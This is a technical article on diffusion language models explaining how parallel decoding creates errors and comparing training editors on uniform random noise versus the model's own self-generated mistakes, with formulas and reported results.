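# Training Generative Models to Correct Errors: Random Noise versus the Model's Own Mistakes

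## How models generate by denoising, and why their errors persist

A diffusion model generates text, images or video by starting from noise and removing it over repeated passes. It does this with a denoiser, a network trained to recover clean data from a damaged version. Engineers make the training examples by damaging real data, so each damaged input has a known clean target. Because the model processes the same output many times, it could in principle correct earlier mistakes in later passes. To learn this, the network needs examples of errors paired with their corrections. The errors can be randomly generated or taken from the model's own outputs, and most of the papers on how much that choice matters appeared in 2025 and 2026.

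Researchers have studied the question most in text. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. A diffusion language model fills many positions at once, in any order, which makes it faster. Inception, the developer of the commercial model Mercury 3, reports in its announcement *Diffusion at Scale* that the model writes 1,068 tokens per second. DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model built on Gemma 4, refines blocks of 256 tokens and averages around 20 tokens per forward pass (one run of the network), according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026). Writing many tokens per pass is also a major source of errors.

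### Writing text from blanks

The most common design for text is the masked diffusion model, whose "noise" consists of blanks, written [MASK]. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model that much later work builds on. The answer starts as a series of blanks after the user's prompt, which stays unchanged. The network reads the whole sequence and outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary at every blank. The sampler (the procedure that turns these probabilities into text) picks a token for each blank, keeps some of its picks and turns the others back into [MASK]. Then the network runs again on the partly filled answer.

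If a sampler fills eight blanks in four passes, the model predicts all eight tokens in the first pass and the sampler keeps two. In the second pass, the model predicts the remaining six, now with the two kept tokens in its input, and the sampler keeps two more. No blanks are left after the fourth pass. A draft is the provisional filling at any stage, and a committed token is one that the sampler has kept for later passes to use as input.

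In theory the sampler should choose at random which tokens to keep, but in practice it keeps those to which the network assigns the highest probability, called its confidence. Some samplers keep a fixed number of tokens per pass. Others keep every token whose confidence exceeds a threshold, or only the token with the highest confidence if none does (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025, *ParallelBench*).

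Training starts from a real text of $L$ tokens. The procedure draws a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and blanks out each token independently with probability $t$. The network, with parameters $\theta$, then has to predict the missing tokens from what is left. Let $m_i$ be 1 if position $i$ is a blank and 0 if its token is visible, and let $q_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the true token there. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over texts, masking rates and choices of blanks, the loss is

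$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L} m_i \log q_i\right].$$

The logarithm penalises the network for giving the true token a low probability. The factor $1/t$ compensates for the small number of blanks in lightly masked texts. At $t=0.25$, a hundred-token text has about 25 blanks, and the factor multiplies the loss on each by four. The whole expression is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of real text, which gives a statistical justification for minimising it.

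Since $m_i$ is 0 wherever a token is visible, the network's predictions at visible positions do not count toward the loss. Visible tokens serve only as evidence about the blanks, and during training that evidence is always correct. Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, sort the positions of a text into blanks, correct visible tokens and wrong visible tokens, and observe that masked training examples never contain the third kind. The network therefore gets no practice at repairing a wrong token, or at leaving a correct token alone when its neighbours are wrong.

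This also makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to which committed tokens need repair. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (CDLM; Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues that without supervision on wrong visible tokens, confidence carries little information about whether a token is reliable. The paper gives a code example in which a model is equally confident in a correct variable and in one that the program never defines.

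### How parallel decoding creates errors

Parallel decoding fills several positions in one step. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong, using two neighbouring blanks that should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability one half. The sampler fills each blank independently, choosing "New" or "Los" for the first and "York" or "Angeles" for the second with equal probability, so it can produce "New Angeles" or "Los York".

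| Pair written | Correct probability | Probability under parallel decoding |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Los Angeles | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 1/4 |
| Los York | 0 | 1/4 |

The network's probabilities at both positions are exactly right, but half of the outputs name a city that does not exist because the sampler ignores the link between the two words. If it had filled in "New" first and run the network again, the second blank would have become "York" with certainty. Sequential decoding takes one run of the network per position (*PIG*, 2026), while parallel decoding takes one run for the whole set.

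Information theory gives the loss a size. For a set $S$ of positions filled together, with $c$ the text already in view and $H$ the entropy (uncertainty in bits), the conditional total correlation is

$$C(S\mid c)=\sum_{i\in S}H(Y_i\mid c)-H(Y_S\mid c).$$

Here $Y_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $Y_S$ is all the tokens in the set taken jointly. Each word in the example carries one bit of uncertainty and the pair together also carries one bit, so the loss is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The loss can be larger on real models. Asadov and colleagues estimated it for blocks of four adjacent tokens chosen in advance. On the base version of LLaDA, the average was 1.78 bits when only the block was blank and 5.47 bits when everything after it was blank too. A sampler that commits only confident tokens should usually have a smaller loss, because positions with little uncertainty can add little to it.

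A better network would not remove the problem. Kang and colleagues prove that the total correlation sets a minimum error for any model that fills positions independently, even an ideal one. This minimum is zero for copying a list, since the input fixes every item, but high for shuffling one, because an item placed in one position must not appear in another. By their formula, an ideal model that shuffles ten items two at a time produces a valid shuffle only about 25% of the time, and the rate falls towards zero as lists grow. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result for blocks of bits that must satisfy a parity rule (a constraint on whether the number of ones is odd or even). The experiment used probabilities from the known true distribution, so the model contributed no error. Parallel decoding still broke the rule close to half the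 time when the rule was nearly strict.

Raising the confidence threshold helps with some tasks but not others. Any threshold above one half makes shuffling safe, because it forces the sampler to commit one item at a time. It can still fail when the model must replace exactly one randomly chosen item in a list of ten. Each position, on its own, has a 90% probability of staying the same, so a sampler that always takes the most likely token, with a threshold of 0.8, commits all ten at once and never replaces any of them.

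Errors also arise when the sampler commits a token too early. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how the sampler can commit confident predictions near the end of a text, where a final answer would go, before the calculation supporting them is complete. Such a token can look fine at the time and turn out to be wrong only once the calculation is written out.

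### Why the sampler keeps the error

A standard sampler fills in only blank positions and copies every token it has already written unchanged into the next pass. This rule comes from training, where masking either leaves a token unchanged or blanks it out. A visible token in a training example is therefore always the original, so copying it forward is correct. During generation, however, the visible tokens are the model's own guesses, and the sampler keeps the wrong ones along with the right ones.

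The term "remasking" can be misleading. Nie and colleagues use it in LLaDA for the step in which the sampler rejects some of the predictions it has just made. *MDPO* (2025) points out that this step scores only positions that were still masked when the pass began, and that tokens from earlier passes stay fixed to the end. *NAVIRA* (2026) describes the same restriction in Dream, another widely used open model. Below, we use "remasking" in the stronger sense of turning a committed token back into [MASK] so that the network predicts it again.

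Once "New Angeles" is in the text, the model uses it as context in every later pass. If the next blanks are for the state and the local baseball team, the model has to predict them from a city that does not exist, and its predictions become context too. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes how such errors accumulate until the generated text drifts away from anything in the training distribution. The general cause is that the inputs a model receives in training differ from those it receives when it generates, which is called the train–inference mismatch or exposure bias. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch as especially severe in diffusion language models because they write so many tokens in parallel.

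### Keeping, overwriting and remasking

A model that can revise has three options for a suspect token. One is to keep it, which is right when the token is correct. A model that revises too often overwrites correct text, so it needs training in keeping tokens as much as in correcting them.

The model can directly overwrite a token that may be wrong with another, which is called token-to-token editing. A denoiser that replaces visible tokens as well as filling blanks is an editor. The editor in LLaDA2.1, for example, replaces a visible token when the network's top candidate for that position is a different token whose probability exceeds a set threshold. Overwriting finishes the repair in a single pass, but the wrong token is still part of the input while the network computes the replacement, and can bias the prediction towards that same token.

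The sampler can also remask the suspect token, which removes it from the context. The network then fills an ordinary blank, as masked training taught it to do. This takes at least one more prediction, and any other wrong tokens nearby stay in the context. ReMDM, a sampler that *NAVIRA* discusses, can remask any token revealed so far. In experiments on texts that had already gone wrong, *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) attributes the effect of remasking simply to the reopening of a committed position.

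Editing and remasking can both repeat the mistakes that parallel decoding causes. If an editor changes both words of "New Angeles" independently in the same pass, it can produce "Los York". If the sampler remasks both words and fills them in together, it again chooses each without knowing the other, so they may still not match. It is safer to revise one word and keep the other as context. This requires the model to identify which tokens are likely to be wrong, which masked training alone does not teach.

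### Two ways to damage a sentence

Training an editor therefore requires texts that contain wrong visible tokens. A training procedure's corruption distribution is the rule it uses to damage clean examples. *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of this distribution as the central design problem in teaching a model to correct itself. It describes a common recipe that masks part of a clean text and replaces the tokens at some of the positions that are still visible. Versions of this recipe differ in where the replacement tokens come from.

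Under uniform noise, the procedure draws each replacement from the whole vocabulary with equal probability, whatever the sentence is about. Under self-generated corruption, the replacements are the model's own predictions. The procedure hides some tokens of the clean text, runs the model on the rest and writes its guesses into the gaps. Guesses that differ from the original text become errors to repair. Schiff and colleagues justify this by treating a model's output as a corrupted version of real data, so its mistakes are another kind of noise for a denoiser to remove.

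In the sentence "The bus leaves the capital and covers 60 × 24 = 1440 km in a day", uniform noise might turn "capital" into "banana", while self-generated corruption might turn "1440" into "4440". *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) gives both substitutions, the first as an illustration of random damage and the second as a mistake LLaDA2.1 made in an actual answer. A reader can spot "banana" from the grammar and topic without following the argument. But "4440" has the right form and stands where a number belongs, so the reader can detect the error only by checking the multiplication.

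In either case the clean target is the original sentence, and the loss can be the same. Only the wrong tokens differ. Sun, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Free Diffusion Language Models*, regard hand-designed corruption as mathematically convenient but poorly matched to the drafts and errors that occur in generation. This suggests that training on self-generated errors should produce a better editor. However, training a finished model further on its own errors also gives it extra training steps, often on new text, and either of these could improve the model whatever the errors looked like. To isolate the effect of where the errors come from, a comparison must hold the clean targets, data and compute fixed. Yao names a random-token baseline, trained on the same data with the same compute, as a next step for that study.

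## Why the source of the training errors should matter

A damaged text could have come from more than one original. An editor can only estimate how likely each original is, and the right estimate depends on which errors are common. The editor learns to make these estimates from the errors in its training data, so an editor trained on one kind of error can handle another kind badly even if its training succeeds completely.

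### What an ideal editor learns

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a clean text $x$ among real texts, and let $C(y\mid x)$ be the corruption distribution, the probability that the training procedure turns $x$ into the damaged text $y$. The network receives $y$ and has to predict $x$ under a logarithmic loss. It minimises that loss on average by giving every possible original its true probability given $y$, which follows from Bayes' rule:

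$$P_C(x\mid y)=\frac{P(x)\,C(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}P(x')\,C(y\mid x')}.$$

*Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (Bengio, Yao and colleagues, 2013) used this relation to explain what denoisers learn under any corruption that can produce a broad enough range of damage. Since $C$ is part of the formula, a different corruption gives a different ideal editor. Two perfectly trained editors can therefore correct the same damaged sentence differently, even if they learned from the same clean texts with the same loss.

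Utpala, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models*, work out the case of a single token. Suppose the procedure keeps each token with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise replaces it. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the visible token given only the rest of the text, and let $\nu$ be the probability that a replacement would be this particular token. Then the probability that the procedure kept the token is

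$$\gamma=\frac{\alpha\pi}{\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\nu}.$$

The formula compares how likely it is that the token was in the original with how likely it is that the corruption put it there. A token that fits the context poorly (a small $\pi$) points to an error only if the corruption produces such tokens often enough to be the better explanation.

In masked training, $\nu$ is zero for every ordinary word, so $\gamma$ is 1 however oddly the word fits.

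### A worked example

Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a procedure that replaces 10% of positions, and a visible token with a probability of 0.01 in its context. Under uniform noise, a replacement would be this token once in 50,000 draws. Now suppose that the replacements come from a model's draft instead, and that the model would write this token here with probability 0.2, twenty times as often as real text does. The two results are

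$$\gamma_{\text{uniform}}=\frac{0.9\times 0.01}{0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.00002}\approx 0.9998,$$

$$\gamma_{\text{draft}}=\frac{0.9\times 0.01}{0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.2}\approx 0.31.$$

This difference determines whether the editor changes a token. Suppose the context gives another token a probability of 0.9. The ideal editor multiplies 0.9 by the probability that the visible token is a replacement. After training on drafts, the alternative gets 0.69 × 0.9, or about 0.62. After training on uniform noise, it gets about 0.0002. Yao ran LLaDA2.1 with an editing threshold of 0.5, at which only the editor trained on drafts would make the change.

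The calculation assumes that, given the surrounding text, the replacement does not depend on the original token. This is exactly true of uniform noise, and also of a draft if the procedure hides only one token, because the model then guesses from the surrounding text alone. If the procedure hides several tokens, the model guesses each one from a text with blanks, but the editor reads a text in which other guesses fill those blanks, so the formula is only approximate. The formula also counts correct guesses as replacements, and counting them as correct tokens instead raises 0.31 to 0.32.

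The gap between the editors depends on how probable the token is in context. The next table varies only that probability.

| Probability of the token in context | Probability that it is original, uniform noise | Probability that it is original, draft errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 0.9999 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 0.31 |
| 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.004 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.04 | less than 0.0001 |

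Both editors accept a token that fits well and reject an absurd one. They disagree about tokens that are unlikely but not absurd. Under uniform noise, a token is more likely to be a replacement than the original only when its probability in context falls below about two in a million. Even with 90% of positions replaced, the figure of 0.9998 falls only to 0.98.

The size of the vocabulary matters much more. With ten possible tokens instead of 50,000, uniform noise would give 0.47 in the original example, because a random draw would often produce a plausible token. Uniform noise may therefore work better on puzzles and digits than on prose. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* replaced 10% of the digits in its test examples with random wrong ones. A model trained only with masking was on average 8.2 times as confident in the clean digits as in the wrong ones. Adding uniform noise to training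 raised the ratio above 10,000. The test errors were also random, so the result shows how well this training works when the test errors resemble the training errors.

With a large vocabulary, a model can even recognise a random token without reading the sentence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, derive the same formula for models that predict the next token from partly randomised text. Their real datasets had at most 7.4 million training tokens, and the random replacements were often tokens that never occurred in the data, so the model could recognise the damaged positions. A larger dataset would contain more of the vocabulary, making this shortcut less useful.

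An editor trained on drafts can also be poorly prepared for random errors. Suppose real text and the draft would each produce "banana" at some position once in ten million times. The editor trained on drafts then gives the token a 90% chance of being original, the same as before seeing it, while the editor trained on uniform noise gives it about 4%. Training on self-generated errors prepares an editor better only to the extent that the errors in generation resemble the drafts used in training.

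Finally, $\pi$ depends on how well the network uses the context. In the earlier example of "60 × 24 = 4440", a network that can do the multiplication should give "4440" a tiny probability, and either kind of training would let it detect the error. The source of the errors matters more when the network has only weak evidence against a token.

### How small errors compound

Before diffusion language models existed, researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's decisions, studied how errors build up. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound when a system trains only on the situations an expert encounters, with a bound on the errors that grows with the square of the task's length.

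Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations that the expert would reach, and the task has $T$ steps. The chance that it makes a first mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, the learner may be in a situation that no training example covered and may get all the remaining steps wrong, up to $T$ of them. The expected number of mistakes can therefore approach $T^2\varepsilon$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction takes the previous output as input. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula for that example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if every input were correct.

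The remedy that Ross and his co-authors propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Its usual form works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm records each situation and the expert's action in it.
2. The algorithm trains a policy (a rule that picks an action for each situation) to copy those actions.
3. The policy performs the task itself, and the algorithm records the situations it reaches. The expert may take over at random on some steps, less often in each round.
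4. The expert labels every recorded situation with the action it would have taken there.
5. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, and the algorithm returns the policy that does best on validation data.

After enough rounds, one of the policies has an expected cost of at most the expert's cost plus roughly $uT\varepsilon_N$ and a constant. The term $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy on the situations recorded over all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the bound is linear in $T$, but if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

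The proof requires an expert who can label any situation the policy reaches, and a bounded, strongly convex loss (one with a single bowl-shaped minimum). Neural networks do not generally satisfy the second condition. The result is also weak if no available policy does well on all the recorded situations, because $\varepsilon_N$ is then large.

Later work weakened the theoretical case for DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that training on expert data alone can also achieve linear growth. Their proof requires a logarithmic loss, the same parameters at every step, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a learner able to represent that expert exactly. Under those conditions, DAgger and similar methods cannot do better without further assumptions. Denoisers use a logarithmic loss and shared parameters, but text usually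 allows several good continuations. For experts who vary their actions, they found that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, and that linear growth again requires mistakes to be recoverable. They still expect methods like DAgger to help in practice, but think existing theory is too coarse to explain when they do.

### Where the comparison with DAgger holds

As Yao points out, a diffusion language model is like the learner in DAgger because its own outputs determine its later inputs. Training on drafts exposes the network to text containing its own predictions, much as step 3 of DAgger exposes a policy to the results of its own actions.

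For continuous data such as images, one can calculate how far ordinary training examples are from the inputs that generation produces. Drozdova, Nguyen and Fleuret (2026), in *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct*, consider a stretch of generation in which the denoiser keeps making the same wrong guess $\bar{x}$ about a clean example $x$. Standard training scales $x$ by a factor $a$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $b$, where $a^2+b^2=1$. In generation, the noisy inputs are centred on $a\bar{x}$ instead of $ax$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is then

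$$\frac{a^2}{2b^2}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2.$$

The same wrong guess causes a larger mismatch as the noise falls. When $a^2$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the divergence grows ninefold. Training on noised copies of $\bar{x}$ reduces the divergence to zero in this idealised case.

The comparison with DAgger fails because the labels come from different sources. In DAgger, an expert looks at the situation the learner reached and advises what to do there. A denoiser has no expert, so it reuses the original text as its target. Suppose the original is "We flew to New York and watched the Mets", the procedure hides the city and the team, and the denoiser's draft reads "We flew to Los Angeles and watched the Dodgers". An expert would leave the draft alone, but the target still requires New York and the Mets, so training penalizes the denoiser for keeping a good sentence. Scheduled sampling, which mixes a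 left-to-right model's own words into its training text, has a related flaw.

Data as Demonstrator is a closer relative. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it as an extension of DAgger to predicting several steps ahead. As the name suggests, it uses recorded data in place of the expert. This works best when there is only one right answer, as with the product of two numbers.

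Drafts made in training can also differ from the texts that a model edits during generation. When a training procedure hides part of a clean text and fills it in one pass, the errors are surrounded by correct words, whereas errors from many passes of generation can accumulate around each other. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch in their method, ProSeCo. Its correction examples contain no blanks, but the texts in ordinary generation contain both blanks and the model's own tokens. DAgger's bound therefore does not apply to these methods, although it shows why training on a model's own outputs could slow the growth of errors.

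### The draft as a noise process

Schiff and colleagues justify ProSeCo differently, with an argument based on a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before it. The chain starts from a partly masked text $z$ and repeats three steps. The denoiser fills in $z$ to produce a draft $y$. A corrector reads $y$ and samples a clean text $\hat{x}$. The usual masking rule then masks part of $\hat{x}$ to give a new text $\hat{z}$. The aim is for $\hat{z}$ to look like masked real text, even after generation has drifted away from such texts.

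The argument treats masking followed by drafting as a single corruption. If $q(z\mid x)$ is the probability that masking turns $x$ into $z$, and $p(y\mid z)$ is the probability that the denoiser then writes the draft $y$, the combined corruption distribution is

$$C(y\mid x)=\sum_z q(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z).$$

Suppose the corrector samples exactly from the Bayes formula for this $C$. If the chain starts from properly masked real text, $\hat{x}$ and $y$ have the same joint distribution as the original text and $y$. So $\hat{x}$ is distributed like real text, and masking it again gives the right distribution for $\hat{z}$. If the chain starts from the wrong distribution, repeating the steps moves it towards the right one, if the chain can reach every text.

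This result holds even if the denoiser's drafts are poor, because the corrector has learned which originals tend to lead to which drafts. A corrector trained on uniform noise would apply the Bayes formula for a different $C$, so the guarantee would no longer hold. This argument for matching the training errors to the model's drafts is more direct than DAgger's and doesn't require an expert.

The paper states its condition on the corrector for one particular $z$, but the corrector receives only $y$. Summing over all the masked texts that could have led to the draft, as above, gives the distribution that minimizes the training loss.

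The sampler used in practice also departs from the theory. It usually picks the most likely token at each position instead of sampling, and the corrector predicts every position independently, so it can still turn "New Angeles" into "Los York". The sampler also reveals high-confidence tokens first, so its partly masked texts differ from those that random masking produces. The guarantee is therefore only approximate for the models people use.

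### The case for uniform noise

Uniform noise is still a valid way to train a generator. Bengio and colleagues proved that alternating between a well-trained denoiser and the corruption it was trained on eventually produces samples from the data distribution. This holds for any corruption that can reach every possible text, including uniform noise. A generator that adds uniform noise between passes keeps its inputs close to those it was trained on. Matching the training errors to the model's own mistakes matters more for a model like LLaDA2.1, which starts from blanks and then has to repair its own drafts.

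The same 2013 paper introduced "walkback", an early form of self-generated corruption. It damages a training example, lets the model reconstruct it, and damages the reconstruction, repeating this for a random number of rounds. The original example is the target for every damaged version. In theory, walkback learns the same data distribution as fixed noise, so any advantage lies in efficiency. On images of handwritten digits, it raised an estimated lower bound on the log-likelihood of the test data from −142 to −116. But walkback also gave the network five damaged versions of each image, so the source of the damage may not explain all of the gain.

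Uniform noise covers every possible error because it can turn any token into any other, so the ideal editor has a defined response even to mistakes the current model never makes. A draft that always takes the model's most likely token offers only one possible replacement at each position. If a different prompt or sampler later leads to other errors, the editor may not have been trained on them. Yao keeps some of the wider coverage by replacing the draft token with a random one in 5% of the filled positions.

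This coverage, however, includes few of the plausible mistakes that matter most. Suppose that 20 of the 50,000 tokens would make a plausible mistake at a given position. Only one random replacement in 2,500 would produce one of them, and with 10% of positions damaged, the editor would get one such example per 25,000 tokens of text. A network with unlimited data could learn from these rare cases, but a real one trains mostly on obvious errors.

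Uniform noise also stays the same throughout training. Self-generated corruption changes whenever the model does, and so does the ideal editor. If training improves the drafts, the old errors become rarer and new ones take their place. The proof for walkback assumes that this process converges. *GSNs* (2015), which covers a broader family of such models, notes that convergence is not guaranteed in practice.

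Another advantage of random replacements is that they take almost no computation, whereas producing a draft requires running the network before the editor can train on it. Schiff and colleagues name the second forward pass in each training step as the main drawback of ProSeCo. With the same amount of computation, a model can therefore train on more text using uniform noise, which might make up for the less realistic errors.

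### Errors that context cannot reveal

Some errors leave no evidence in the text. In "The meeting starts at 3 pm", the original time may have been 4 pm, and if nothing else mentions the time, no editor can tell. The formula for a single token shows this limit clearly in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{\pi}{\nu}.$$

If each token appears in the draft exactly as often as it does in real text in that context, then $\pi=\nu$ and the last factor is 1. With 10% of positions replaced, every token then has a 90% chance of being original. Self-generated corruption can therefore teach an editor to look for mistakes that the model makes too often, such as a wrong digit at the end of a correct calculation, but not to detect a wrong token that is as common in the drafts as in real text.

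Errors from parallel decoding, such as "New Angeles", are often easier to detect because an editor reads both words together, but the editor still may not be able to determine which word to change. Utpala and colleagues point out that when a token does not fit its context, the fault may lie with the token or with its neighbours. If the rest of the text never identifies the city, both "New York" and "Los Angeles" are reasonable repairs, and the editor cannot determine which was the original, whatever errors it was trained on.

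## What training on uniform noise teaches, and what it costs

Uniform noise is the older way to give a text model practice with wrong tokens. D3PM, a 2021 framework by Austin and colleagues for diffusion on discrete data, covered both random replacement and masking. A model trained only on uniform noise starts from random tokens and can change any of them in any pass. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* reports that later work found random replacement destroyed too much of a text's meaning, and that masking became the standard because it was more stable to train. Interest in uniform noise returned once researchers wanted masked models that could revise their own text.

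### Mixing blanks with random tokens

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, combined the two kinds of damage in one model, known as GIDD. For an original token $x$, a damaged version $z$ and a noise level $t$ between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully damaged), the corruption distribution is

$$q_t(z\mid x)=\alpha_t\,[z=x]+(1-\alpha_t)\,\pi_t(z).$$

The bracket is 1 if the token is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The procedure keeps the token with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise draws a replacement from $\pi_t$. The procedure is masked diffusion if $\pi_t$ always gives [MASK], and uniform diffusion if $\pi_t$ gives every word the same probability. In GIDD, $\pi_t$ can change with the noise level.

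The experiments used a schedule with one main setting, $p_u$, which is the share of random tokens halfway between clean text and full damage. With $u_t=\frac{2p_u}{1-p_u}\sqrt{t(1-t)}$, the expected shares of original, blank and random tokens are

$$\frac{1-t}{1+u_t},\qquad \frac{t}{1+u_t},\qquad \frac{u_t}{1+u_t}.$$

For $p_u=0.2$, this gives the following mixtures.

| Noise level | Original | Blank | Random | Random, as a share of visible tokens |
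|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 78% | 13% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 9% | 13% | 14% |

Generation runs down this table, starting from a text of blanks. The model therefore learns to treat most visible tokens as probably wrong early on, and as more likely to be correct as the text fills up. The loss covers every position, so the model is also trained to keep correct tokens.

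GIDD can change visible tokens during generation, and von Rütte and colleagues added a separate self-correction step for finished texts:

1. The network reads the whole text and outputs probabilities for every position.
2. The sampler draws a token for each position, usually at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens.
3. Among the draws that differ from the current text, the sampler writes in only the one with the highest probability.
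4. The procedure repeats until the text stops improving by the network's own measure, the share of tokens that are its first choice.

Changing one token at a time avoids the mismatches that parallel decoding causes. This procedure needs a stopping rule because it often ends up alternating between versions of the text that the network scores equally.

### What the correction step achieved

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text of $L$ tokens:

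$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Validation perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text it was not trained on. For diffusion models, researchers calculate an upper bound on it. Generative perplexity measures how well a second, stronger language model predicts the text generated by the model being evaluated. Lower is better in both cases.

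The self-correction step changed up to 10% of the tokens and improved GIDD's generative perplexity by up to 55%, as measured with Gemma 2 9B. In the version trained without uniform noise, the step changed just as many tokens but barely improved the text. von Rütte and colleagues suspect that even this small improvement came from a numerical quirk that put about 10 random tokens into each training batch of 262,144. Their own version of a standard masked model was trained without these random tokens, and the correction step made its text worse. The two masked models also differed in other details, so the random tokens may not explain the difference in results.

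Training on uniform noise also lowered generative perplexity before any separate correction step. With 32 passes, the 110-million-parameter GIDD model scored 387 when trained with $p_u=0.1$ and 904 when trained with masking alone, while the standard masked model scored 1,302. Extra passes could not replace the correction step. In the 320-million-parameter models, perplexity levelled off at around 200 with ordinary generation but fell below 100 with self-correction.

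### What generative perplexity misses

Generative perplexity rewards text that the scoring model predicts easily, which can include repetitive text. von Rütte and colleagues demonstrated this by stopping their samplers from choosing any token below a minimum probability. As they raised the minimum, generative perplexity fell steadily under GPT-2 Large, the scoring model that earlier papers usually used. But at a minimum of one in a thousand, a masked model produced sentence after sentence about a vehicle located on the side of a vehicle. Rounding errors in some common samplers unintentionally impose a tiny minimum, so two papers can report different scores for models of the same quality.

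Scores from different judges are not comparable either. Many papers also report the entropy of the words in each text, which falls when a model repeats itself. *Next-Concept Modeling* (Kumbong, Khare and colleagues, 2026) reports it because a model can lower its generative perplexity by writing less varied text.

Neither number measures whether a text is true. In one of GIDD's published corrections, the model changed "France" to "Mexico" in a sentence that called Mexico City the largest city in France. In another, it made a garbled sentence about American manufacturing read more smoothly but changed the factories' location from America to Europe. Both changes can make a text more predictable, but only the first makes it more accurate.

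### Correcting without remasking

In GIDD's corruption process, a blank can turn back into a random word as the noise increases. Generation reverses this process, so the sampler sometimes replaces a word in two steps, first turning it back into a blank and then filling the blank. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called SCDD that removes the extra step.

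SCDD uses one schedule to set the probability $v_t$ that a token is still visible and another to set the probability $k_t$ that a visible token is still the original. The shares of original, random and blank tokens are then $v_tk_t$, $v_t(1-k_t)$ and $1-v_t$. Neither probability rises as the noise increases, and a blank always stays blank. So during generation a word never turns into a blank, and the sampler corrects a wrong word by overwriting it directly. Wang and colleagues set the two schedules to give the same mix of original, random and blank tokens as GIDD at each noise level. The two models therefore train on the same kind of errors, but differ in how tokens change between levels and in how the loss weights them.

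They trained small models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured generative perplexity with GPT-2 Large. The table gives results for the better GIDD and SCDD settings and for ReMDM, which adds remasking to the model trained only on blanks.

| Model | 32 passes | 128 passes | 1,024 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking only | 169.9 | 104.7 | 88.5 |
| Masking only, with ReMDM | 166.3 | 95.9 | 68.3 |
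| GIDD, $p_u=0.1$ | 82.1 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| SCDD, $p_u=0.2$ | 74.5 | 60.7 | 55.7 |

Training on uniform noise helped most with few passes, when parallel decoding causes the most errors. On LM1B, a dataset of single news sentences, the advantage disappeared with more passes. From 128 passes onward, the masked model scored better than GIDD (123.0 against 131.9, where lower is better). At 256 passes, the best result came from ReMDM, which remasks with a model that never trained on errors. It scored 96.8, against 102.6 for SCDD.

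SCDD's lead over GIDD is harder to interpret, because the retrained GIDD was much weaker than the original. Its validation perplexity was 31.54, whereas von Rütte and colleagues reported 23.67 for the same model size, noise setting and number of training tokens. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to compare the two models' reconstructions of 256 damaged texts. At 1,024 passes, it chose SCDD's in 60.6% of cases but rated both models below 2 out of 10 for clarity. At 32 passes, it chose SCDD's in 55.9% of cases, a difference that was not statistically significant.

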